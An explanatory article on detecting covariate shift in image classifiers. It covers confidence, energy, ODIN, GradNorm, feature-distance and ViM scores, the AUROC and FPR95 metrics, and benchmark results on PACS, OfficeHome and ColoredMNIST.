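# Detecting covariate shift in image classifiers: confidence baselines, out-of-distribution detectors and interpolation with training images

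## What does it mean to detect covariate shift in an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as horse, dog or guitar. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from a large set of labelled examples. Developers usually measure accuracy on new images of the same kind as the examples, but a classifier trained on photographs may receive drawings when it is in use. Researchers call this a covariate shift, meaning that the pictures look different but the things in them still belong to the classes on the list. A domain is a source or style of images, such as photographs or sketches. Detecting covariate shift means deciding whether a single image comes from a domain that was absent from the training set.

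Suppose a network has learned from photographs only, and a user gives it a pencil sketch of a horse. The network passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw number per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For logits $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_N}}.$$

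The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network tends to assign a high probability to the correct class of each training photograph. After training, those numbers stay fixed, and the network uses them to process the sketch.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the list contains only horse, dog and giraffe. If a photograph of a horse produces logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the sketch produces 2, 1.5 and 1, softmax gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The classifier labels both images "horse", with confidence 0.84 for the photograph and 0.51 for the sketch.

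The classifier still labels the sketch correctly but with less confidence, so low confidence could be a warning sign of covariate shift. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that confidence will drop. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, with no option for "unlike anything in training", and the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a confidence of 91%.

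### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its class. The distribution $p(x)$ describes how common each sort of image is among those that reach a classifier, and the labelling rule $p(y|x)$ gives the probability of each class for a particular image. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes between training and use while $p(y|x)$ stays the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses this definition, as does most of the field. For example, sketches might be absent from the training images but common in use, while a sketch of a horse still belongs to the class "horse".

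Semantic shift occurs when images belong to classes that were not in the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that then has to label an airplane, so neither of its possible labels is correct.

Covariate shift leaves $p(y|x)$ unchanged, but a training set of photographs contains no sketches, so it cannot determine what $p(y|x)$ is for a sketch. The definition in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) allows for this, because it lets shifted images lie in regions that the training data never covered. The rule people use to name things stays the same, but the network has only learned an approximation of it from photographs. That approximation may fail on sketches, so accuracy can drop sharply even though the correct labels have not changed.

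The definition of semantic shift is also unsettled. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), points out that a change in the classes changes the images as well. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes semantic shift as a change in which $p(x)$ stays roughly the same. The survey's description fits the airplane better, since airplanes do not look much like cats. In practice, $p(x)$ usually changes in both kinds of shift, and they differ in whether the image's class is on the classifier's list.

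It is sometimes unclear whether an image shows covariate shift or a new class. In the ImageNet-OOD study, Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives an image of a cat. If the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is arguably an unfamiliar example of a known class, animals, rather than a new class.

Covariate shifts also vary in kind. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) separates changes of style, such as natural images versus sketches, from changes within one domain, such as different lighting, another camera or a degraded sensor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, which is a lighting change.

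### Three tasks that get confused

Researchers often try the same scores on three detection tasks, so the tasks are easy to confuse, but they differ in what counts as the right answer.

Covariate shift detection is the task of determining whether an image of a familiar class comes from an unseen domain. The right answer depends only on where the training images came from. In 2022, Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang built a benchmark for this task from datasets already sorted by domain, in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity*.

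New-class detection means telling whether an image shows a class missing from the training list, so the list alone determines which images count as new. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel defined out-of-distribution (OOD) detection more broadly, as telling whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. The name still suggests that broader problem, but most work called OOD detection is now about new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), for instance, counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them.

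Failure detection aims to identify a classifier's wrong predictions, whatever the cause. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines a failure as a predicted class that differs from the true one. This depends on the classifier, so the same sketch can be a failure for one network and a success for another.

If the network trained on photographs correctly labels a sketch of a horse, a covariate shift detector should still flag the sketch because the training set contained no sketches. A new-class detector should accept it because "horse" is one of the network's classes, and a failure detector should accept it because the label is correct. The table compares this case with four others.

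| Image and predicted label | Covariate shift detection | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a horse, labelled "horse" | accept | accept | accept |
| Photo of a horse, labelled "dog" | accept | accept | flag |
| Sketch of a horse, labelled "horse" | flag | accept | accept |
| Sketch of a horse, labelled "dog" | flag | accept | flag |
| Photo of an airplane, not on the list | outside the task | flag | flag |

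The correctly labelled sketch is the case that causes trouble when people apply results from one task to another. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading OOD detectors rely so heavily on covariate shift that they can easily reject shifted images of known classes. Rejecting these images is a fault in new-class detection but the desired behaviour in covariate shift detection.

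### Why want an alarm at all?

The usual response to covariate shift is domain generalization, which means training classifiers to stay accurate on domains outside the training set. If this worked perfectly, flagging a sketch that the classifier labels correctly would seem like a nuisance.

Classifiers trained to handle new domains still make many errors. A common test is PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches. In the single-source version, researchers train on one domain and test on the other three. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) lists an accuracy of 42.20% for ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, after ordinary training on photos, and an average of 60.70% over the four possible sources. *PAPT++* (September 2026) raises that average to 73.43% with the same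 network, which still leaves more than a quarter of the images from new domains mislabeled. Gokhale and colleagues argue that where accuracy under shift is low, flagging the shift matters as much as improving the accuracy.

Anthony and colleagues argue that a classifier should give no answer on some shifted images, even when its answer would be right. A shift can hide or distort the visual cues that a clinical decision needs, and a correct label is then luck. They trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign skin lesions on images without ink annotations, then tested them on images with ink. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black. The medical metadata doesn't record the ink, so a detector can find it only from the image.

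Detecting covariate shift can also be useful for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Viviers and colleagues note that in some specialized imaging applications, the shift can indicate a system failure, which the operator would want to know about regardless of the classifier's label.

Some researchers question the value of detecting covariate shift. Li and colleagues observe that shifts between hospitals, cities and machines are the norm, and that it has become popular to detect them instead of building classifiers that generalize to them. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, researchers should test detectors on errors, because what counts as an outlier under covariate shift is "highly subjective". A benchmark avoids this problem by fixing the domains in advance, but a hospital cannot do that, and Anthony and colleagues concede that shifts range continuously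 from harmless to disastrous.

The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues calls covariate shift detection controversial for most tasks but reasonable for high-risk ones such as medical image classification, where a model should perhaps answer only for images just like its training data. The value of detection depends largely on whether a correct answer on unfamiliar input should be trusted. Someone sorting clip art can use such answers, so flagging the images would deprive them of useful labels. With the 42% classifier above, flagging every image from a new domain discards the correct 42% of labels along with the incorrect 58%.

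### The threshold, AUROC and FPR95

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each image, which should be higher for in-domain images, and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. If $S(x) \geq \gamma$, the detector accepts the image as in-domain; otherwise it flags a covariate shift. The classifier's confidence is one possible $S$. This rule applies to one image at a time, whereas tests such as Detectron, described in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), look for a shift in a whole set of samples.

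Gokhale and colleagues choose $\gamma$ so that 95% of in-domain images pass. This requires no shifted images, which is useful because the new domain isn't known in advance. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for diagnosing skin conditions, applies the same rule to a different score, which measures how well the main patterns in the training images' features can reconstruct those of a new image. Its threshold is 0.9426, the 5th percentile of the scores on held-out images from the training source. By design, the rule falsely flags about one familiar image in twenty.

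Two metrics are standard for comparing detectors. In both, in-domain images are the positive class, so a "false positive" is a shifted image that the detector labels as in-domain, not an in-domain image that it flags as shifted, as one might expect.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-domain images accepted against the share of shifted images accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a simpler interpretation of AUROC as the chance that a random in-domain image scores higher than a random shifted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that shifted images tend to score higher than in-domain ones.

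Suppose four in-domain images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four shifted images score 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. Pairing each in-domain image with each shifted image gives 16 pairs. The in-domain scores 0.95 and 0.90 are each higher than all four shifted scores, 0.80 is higher than three, and 0.60 is higher than two. The in-domain image therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, where 0.8 to 0.9 is good, 0.6 to 0.7 is poor and 0.5 to 0.6 is a fail.

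FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold accepts 95% of in-domain images, meaning the probability that an out-of-distribution image passes as in-distribution (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*). A lower FPR95 is better. With only four in-domain images, rejecting one would leave 75%, so all four must pass, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the four shifted images, at 0.85 and 0.70, also pass, so FPR95 is 1/2.

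AUROC and FPR95 can respond differently to the same change. If the lowest in-domain score falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and the other scores stay the same, that image beats one shifted image instead of two, and AUROC falls from 13/16 to 12/16. But the threshold must drop to 0.52 to keep that image, which also lets in the shifted image at 0.55, so the false acceptance rate rises from 1/2 to 3/4. FPR95 depends on the few lowest-scoring in-domain images, while AUROC averages over all pairs.

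Neither number depends on how common shifted images are, but in use this strongly affects how many of a detector's alarms are real. If 20 of 1,000 images are sketches and the other 980 are photographs, a detector with an FPR95 of 1/2 flags 10 of the sketches and 5% of the photographs, which is 49, so 10 of its 59 alarms are real.

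## How does a detector turn one image into a score?

A neural network computes several sets of numbers as it classifies an image, and a detector can build its score from any of them. The second-to-last layer produces the feature vector $z$, a list of numbers that summarizes the image (512 of them in ResNet-18). The last layer multiplies $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant for each class to produce the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

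The eight scores below use the probabilities, the logits, the features or gradients. A gradient measures how much an output changes when a pixel or a weight changes slightly. All eight are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier. Higher scores again mean more familiar images, so some signs are reversed from the original papers. Most of those papers aimed to detect new classes rather than new domains, and their first comparisons with confidence reflect that aim.

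### Confidence, the maximum logit and energy

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is simply the classifier's confidence:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

This score needs no extra computation, since the classifier already produces it. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 for catching both wrong predictions and inputs from a different distribution. They did not claim that the probabilities were accurate. Their classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, averaged 66% confidence on the test images it got wrong, and their digit classifier averaged 86% on its mistakes. But mistakes still tended to get lower confidence than correct answers, and a detector only needs that ordering. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.97 on digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (the ten-class version of CIFAR-100) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. For telling CIFAR-10 test images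 from photographs of scenes, it was 0.95. The digit classifier gave random noise high confidence, but real digits usually got more, so the AUROC for detecting noise was still 0.90.

One of their tests resembles covariate shift, although it uses text. They trained a program to label words by part of speech on *Wall Street Journal* articles, then ran it on tweets and weblogs. Confidence separated words in newspaper articles from words in tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but from words in weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61. Average confidence on weblog words was 93%, so a mild change of style had hardly lowered it.

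The maximum logit leaves out the softmax step:

$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_k f_k.$$

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit this score to a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and others on scaling detection to real-world settings. The score takes as little computation as MSP and keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards.

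The energy score uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{E}}(x) = \log \left( e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_N} \right).$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score because networks can give very high confidence to images far from the training data. The name comes from physics, where energy is the negative of this score, so familiar images have low energy. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. This effect is indirect, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the training objective rewards only a wider gap between the correct class's logit and the others.

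They first compared the two scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with six sets of unrelated images such as textures, house numbers and scenes. The average FPR95 was 33% with energy and 51% with MSP. The average AUROC differed much less, at 0.919 with energy and 0.909 with MSP, and MSP had the higher AUROC on textures and house numbers.

### Why energy and confidence can disagree

A short derivation connects the three scores. Let $f_{\max}$ be the largest logit. MSP is $e^{f_{\max}}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so its logarithm is

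$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = f_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{f_k} = f_{\max} - S_{\text{E}},$$

and therefore

$$S_{\text{E}} = f_{\max} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}.$$

If every logit rises by 5, the energy score and the maximum logit both rise by 5, but MSP stays the same because it depends only on the differences between logits.

Because of the minus sign, higher confidence means a *lower* energy score when the maximum logit is fixed. A large logit for another class reduces confidence but adds to the sum. This effect is limited because MSP is never below $1/N$, so the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log N$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The two scores often rank images in much the same way.

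Suppose image A has logits (10, 8, 0) and image B has logits (4, 0, 0). For image A, the exponentials are about 22,026, 2,981 and 1, which sum to 25,008. MSP is 22,026/25,008 = 0.881, and the energy score is log 25,008 = 10.13. For image B, the exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1, so MSP is 54.6/56.6 = 0.965 and the energy score is log 56.6 = 4.04. Image B therefore looks more familiar than image A by MSP but less familiar by energy.

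The network has strong evidence for two classes in image A and weak evidence for just one in image B. Energy gives the better warning when a new drawing style shrinks all the logits but leaves one class clearly ahead, while MSP is better when the style makes classes hard to tell apart but the logits stay large. Liu and colleagues give a real example of shrinking logits, in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

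They call MSP a biased score because familiar images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, and the log of MSP is the first minus the second, which cancels part of the signal. This is a good argument when logit size separates the two groups of images, but it doesn't show that logit size will be informative for every shift.

### ODIN and GradNorm

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before softmax, and it changes the image slightly:

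$$S_T(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = S_T(\tilde{x}).$$

The network first classifies the image. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the confidence. ODIN moves every pixel by the small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction and classifies the changed image. Liang and colleagues expected this change to raise the confidence of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones.

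The temperature can be as high as 1,000, which squeezes all the probabilities towards $1/N$. The order of the images still carries information. For large $T$, the exponentials are nearly straight lines, and

$$S_T(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar{f}}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of all the logits. High-temperature ODIN without the nudge thus ranks images by how far the largest logit stands above the average. That distance is 4 for image A and 2.67 for image B, so ODIN agrees with energy here and disagrees with MSP. Unlike energy, though, it doesn't change when all the logits rise together. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the effect of a large temperature as turning the softmax score back into a score on logits, and adds that the exact value of $T$ matters little once it is large enough.

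In the first tests, ODIN did much better than MSP. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and shrunken crops of ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 34.7% for MSP and 4.3% for ODIN. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each test set using 1,000 images from that set. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly matters, but someone deploying a classifier often has no examples of the coming shift.

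ODIN is also slow. Guglielmo and Masana timed it on a ResNet-18 at 89 milliseconds per batch of images, against 18 for energy.

GradNorm uses gradients with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compare the network's prediction with a uniform prediction that gives each of the $N$ classes probability $1/N$. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in this divergence's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. They expected familiar images to produce larger gradients.

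The gradient simplifies to a product, so no backward pass is necessary:

$$S_{\text{GN}}(x) = \Big(\sum_i |z_i|\Big) \Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{N}\big|\Big).$$

GradNorm multiplies the total size of the features by the distance of the prediction from uniform. The second factor is 1.09 for image A and 1.26 for image B, so on its own it ranks B above A, as MSP does. But if the total feature size is more than about 15% larger for A than for B, GradNorm gives A the higher score.

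Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using unfamiliar images of plants and animals, scenes and textures. The average FPR95 was 77% for MSP, 71% for energy and 55% for GradNorm. GradNorm multiplies a factor from the features by one from the prediction, and the product had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the features alone and 0.82 for the prediction alone. The researchers did not aim to detect covariate shift, because they expected models to generalize to it.

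### Distances in feature space

The remaining scores compare the new image's features with those of the training images, so someone must keep the training set or a summary of it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a cloud of points with a normal distribution. They compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features spread around the class averages. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

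$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary little. An image can therefore be close to a class average in Euclidean distance and still get a poor score.

Lee and colleagues wanted one detector for both out-of-distribution images and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP, 13.5% for ODIN and 45.5% for the formula above. The formula's FPR95 fell to 3.6% only after they also altered the image slightly, as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers. The basic formula needs one pass over the labelled training images beforehand and little compute afterwards. The full version needs a gradient for each layer,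 and validation images to weight the layers.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, objected that the clouds are not normal. They ran a statistical test on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their k-nearest-neighbour score, kNN, makes no assumption about shape:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert.$$

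Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training image in feature space, after rescaling every feature vector to length one. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. They found that the distance performs poorly without the rescaling, even though rescaling removes the size of the features, one of the two things GradNorm uses.

On CIFAR-10 with five sets of unfamiliar images, average FPR95 was 57.7% for MSP, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for kNN. The kNN detector has to store a feature vector for every training image. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 512 features each, that is 25.6 million numbers, which search software can look through in milliseconds.

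These distances and confidence can each catch images that the other misses. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) found in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* that MSP and ODIN catch shifted images near the boundary between classes, while Mahalanobis distance catches those far from the training data. The Domain Interpolation Sensitivity score of Gokhale and colleagues also needs training images, but it blends them with the test image instead of measuring distances.

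Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, observed that some unfamiliar images are easy to spot in the features and hard to spot in the logits, and others the other way round. Their method adds an imaginary class for unfamiliar images. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the calculation, which goes as follows:

1. Collect the training features and measure them from an origin that absorbs the constants in the last layer. Find the few directions in which they extend furthest, which together form the principal space.
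2. For a new image, compute the residual $r(x)$, the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside the principal space.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that on training images the average of $\alpha r$ equals the average maximum logit. The result is the virtual logit.
4. Apply softmax to the real logits and the virtual logit together. The probability of the imaginary class measures how unfamiliar the image is.

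This probability equals $1/(1 + e^{S_{\text{E}} - \alpha r})$, so it ranks images exactly as the simpler score

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_{\text{E}}(x) - \alpha \, r(x)$$

does, with the order reversed. ViM is thus the energy score with a penalty for features that point in unusual directions. If image A has a virtual logit of 9 and image B has one of 2, their scores are 1.13 and 2.04, and B becomes the more familiar image despite its much lower energy score. The preparation needs the training images but not their labels. Wang and colleagues tested ViM on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

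### How the scores rank on new classes in 2026

Each of these first results came from a few networks and a few sets of unfamiliar images, sometimes with settings tuned on those same sets. The OpenOOD benchmark now runs many detectors under one protocol. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the average AUROC of 22 detectors, including all eight described here, on OpenOOD's new-class tests. It uses ResNet-18 for the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

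| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| Maximum logit | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.843 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.840 |
| ODIN | 0.863 | 0.795 | 0.836 |
| GradNorm | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.833 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.667 |
| kNN | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| ViM | 0.919 | 0.795 | 0.844 |

The large early gains have mostly shrunk. ODIN trails MSP on CIFAR-10, the training set on which it once cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. GradNorm beats MSP on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues introduced it, but does little better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Energy and the maximum logit are almost tied everywhere, as the identity suggests. kNN leads on both CIFAR sets and ViM leads on ImageNet, both narrowly.

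OpenOOD sorts its new classes for ImageNet into "near" ones, which resemble the training classes, and "far" ones. MSP looks weak on average because the later scores do better on the far classes, where ViM has an AUROC of 0.927 and MSP 0.852. On the near classes MSP gets 0.760, and of the other seven scores only the maximum logit does better, at 0.765. ViM gets 0.721 and kNN 0.711.

The type of network matters just as much. In a second comparison by Mondal and colleagues, with classifiers trained on ImageNet and eight sets of new-class images, energy outperforms MSP on a ResNet-50 (0.810 to 0.763), but MSP outperforms energy on a vision transformer, ViT-B-16 (0.774 to 0.677). Results for Mahalanobis distance also vary. Its AUROC of 0.667 in the table comes from one ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana measured an average FPR95 of 34% for it on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and 50%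 on a ResNet-50 trained differently from the one in the table.

The detectors with the highest AUROC on ImageNet now edit the features before computing the energy score. AdaSCALE multiplies each image's features by a factor that depends on how they react to a small change in the image. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, it has an AUROC of 0.916 on ResNet-50, against 0.840 for plain energy. ASH-S, a related method that sets the smaller features to zero and enlarges the rest, gets 0.897 on ResNet-50 but 0.227 on ViT-B/16, far worse than guessing (0.5). Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failure to negative feature values, which vision transformers produce in the edited layer and ResNet-50 does not.

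## Did confidence beat out-of-distribution detectors at spotting unseen domains?

Confidence beat the out-of-distribution detectors on average, but mostly by small margins, and none of the scores would have worked as an alarm. In a benchmark presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, Gokhale and colleagues compared MSP with energy, ODIN and GradNorm, each of which had beaten MSP at detecting new classes when it was introduced.

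The benchmark reuses datasets from research on domain generalization. For each dataset, Gokhale and colleagues trained one classifier on a single domain and tested it on images from all the domains. The domains share the same classes, so a detector can't identify an unseen domain by its unfamiliar kinds of object. All four scores are post-hoc, as is the paper's own method, DIS, which outperformed them on average, also by small margins.

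### Three sets of images

PACS is named after its domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Li, Yang and colleagues built it for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, which differed in little more than the camera or how they were collected. They took images from Google Images and existing photo and sketch collections, and kept seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Gokhale and colleagues trained on the photos.

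OfficeHome has more classes than PACS and fewer images of each. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, collected about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday objects. The "real" domain contains ordinary camera photographs, as few as 23 for some classes. The "product" domain contains pictures from Amazon that show the object without a background. The other two domains are clipart and art, which includes paintings, sketches and ornaments. Gokhale and colleagues trained on the real images, so the product images differ from the training images far less than sketches differ from photos in PACS.

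ColoredMNIST is an artificial dataset made from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. It has two classes, low digits (0 to 4) and high digits (5 to 9), and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, according to *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021). Each digit is red or green, with probabilities that depend on its label. In the "+90" domain, 90% of the images labelled "high" are red and 90% of those labelled "low" are green, according to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022). The "+80" domain has the same pattern at 80%. The "-90" domain reverses the pattern, so only 10% of the "high" images are red. Gokhale and colleagues trained on +90, where colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does.

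For training, they followed DomainBed, the code and protocol for comparing domain generalization methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). The main text names ResNet-18 as the network for all three datasets, but the caption of the ColoredMNIST results mentions a "CNN" (convolutional neural network). The caption is probably right, because DomainBed and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) both use a small convolutional network for digits.

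### The AUROC results

The table gives the AUROC for telling the training domain from each new domain.

| New domain | MSP | Energy | ODIN | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, art | 0.686 | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.648 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 0.638 | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.611 |
| OfficeHome, product | 0.553 | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.554 |
| **OfficeHome, average** | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| PACS, art | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.630 |
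| PACS, cartoon | 0.416 | 0.425 | 0.410 | 0.398 |
| PACS, sketch | 0.752 | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.654 |
| **PACS, average** | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.598 | 0.561 |
| ColoredMNIST, +80 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| ColoredMNIST, -90 | 0.665 | 0.662 | 0.665 | 0.627 |
| **ColoredMNIST, average** | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.574 |

In 24 comparisons, one for each of the other three scores on each of the eight new domains, MSP has the higher AUROC in 18, ties in three and loses three. This fairly consistent lead is surprising because the newer scores were supposed to be improvements.

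Gokhale and colleagues describe the newer scores as "much worse" than MSP on all three benchmarks, but their results don't support this for energy or ODIN. Energy trails MSP by only 0.0006 on PACS, where it is ahead on both art and cartoons, and by 0.0013 on ColoredMNIST. Its only clear deficit is 0.024 on OfficeHome. ODIN trails by 0.022 on OfficeHome and 0.013 on PACS, and matches MSP exactly on ColoredMNIST. "Much worse" does fit GradNorm on PACS, where it trails by 0.051 on average and by 0.099 on sketches.

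The benchmark also has a text version, in which BERT, a language model, is trained on Yelp reviews and tested on reviews from three other sources. The average AUROC is 0.694 for MSP, 0.689 for GradNorm and 0.686 for energy, so "much worse" doesn't describe the text results well either.

AUROC varies far more between domains than between detection scores. On PACS, the AUROC of MSP ranges from 0.416 on cartoons to 0.752 on sketches. No average in the table is above 0.626, so all of them are poor or a fail on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale.

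The tie between ODIN and MSP on ColoredMNIST follows from the formulas. With only two classes, ODIN's score before it changes the image is

$$S_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|f_1 - f_2|/T}},$$

which rises with the gap between the two logits at any temperature $T$. Temperature therefore cannot change the order of the images, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on anything else. ODIN's other ingredient, the small change to each pixel, could still have reordered them. Since the results match to four decimals, that change was probably zero or too small to matter. The paper gives neither the temperature nor the size of the change. This leaves some doubt about how fair the test of ODIN was, because Liang and colleagues had tuned both settings on images from each test set.

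### Nine shifted images in ten get through

FPR95 is the share of shifted images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain images. Random guessing would score 95%, so a useful detector must score well below that.

| New domain | MSP | Energy | ODIN | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, art | 87.6% | 90.8% | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 92.0% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
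| OfficeHome, product | 95.5% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| **OfficeHome, average** | 91.7% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| PACS, art | 88.7% | 87.8% | 90.6% | 87.8% |
| PACS, cartoon | 97.6% | 96.4% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| PACS, sketch | 85.1% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| **PACS, average** | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| ColoredMNIST, +80 | 93.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| ColoredMNIST, -90 | 89.5% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
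| **ColoredMNIST, average** | 91.6% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 91.7% |

The average miss rates all lie between 90% and 94%, so anyone who relied on these detectors alone would miss about nine shifted images in ten. In the best single case, MSP flags 15% of the sketches while also flagging 5% of the photos.

MSP's lead mostly disappears on FPR95, where lower is better. MSP does better in 13 of the 24 comparisons, does worse in nine and ties in two. GradNorm has the best average on OfficeHome and energy has the best on ColoredMNIST, which contradicts the paper's statement that the newer methods do worse than MSP on both metrics. All of these differences are small compared with how far every score is from a working detector.

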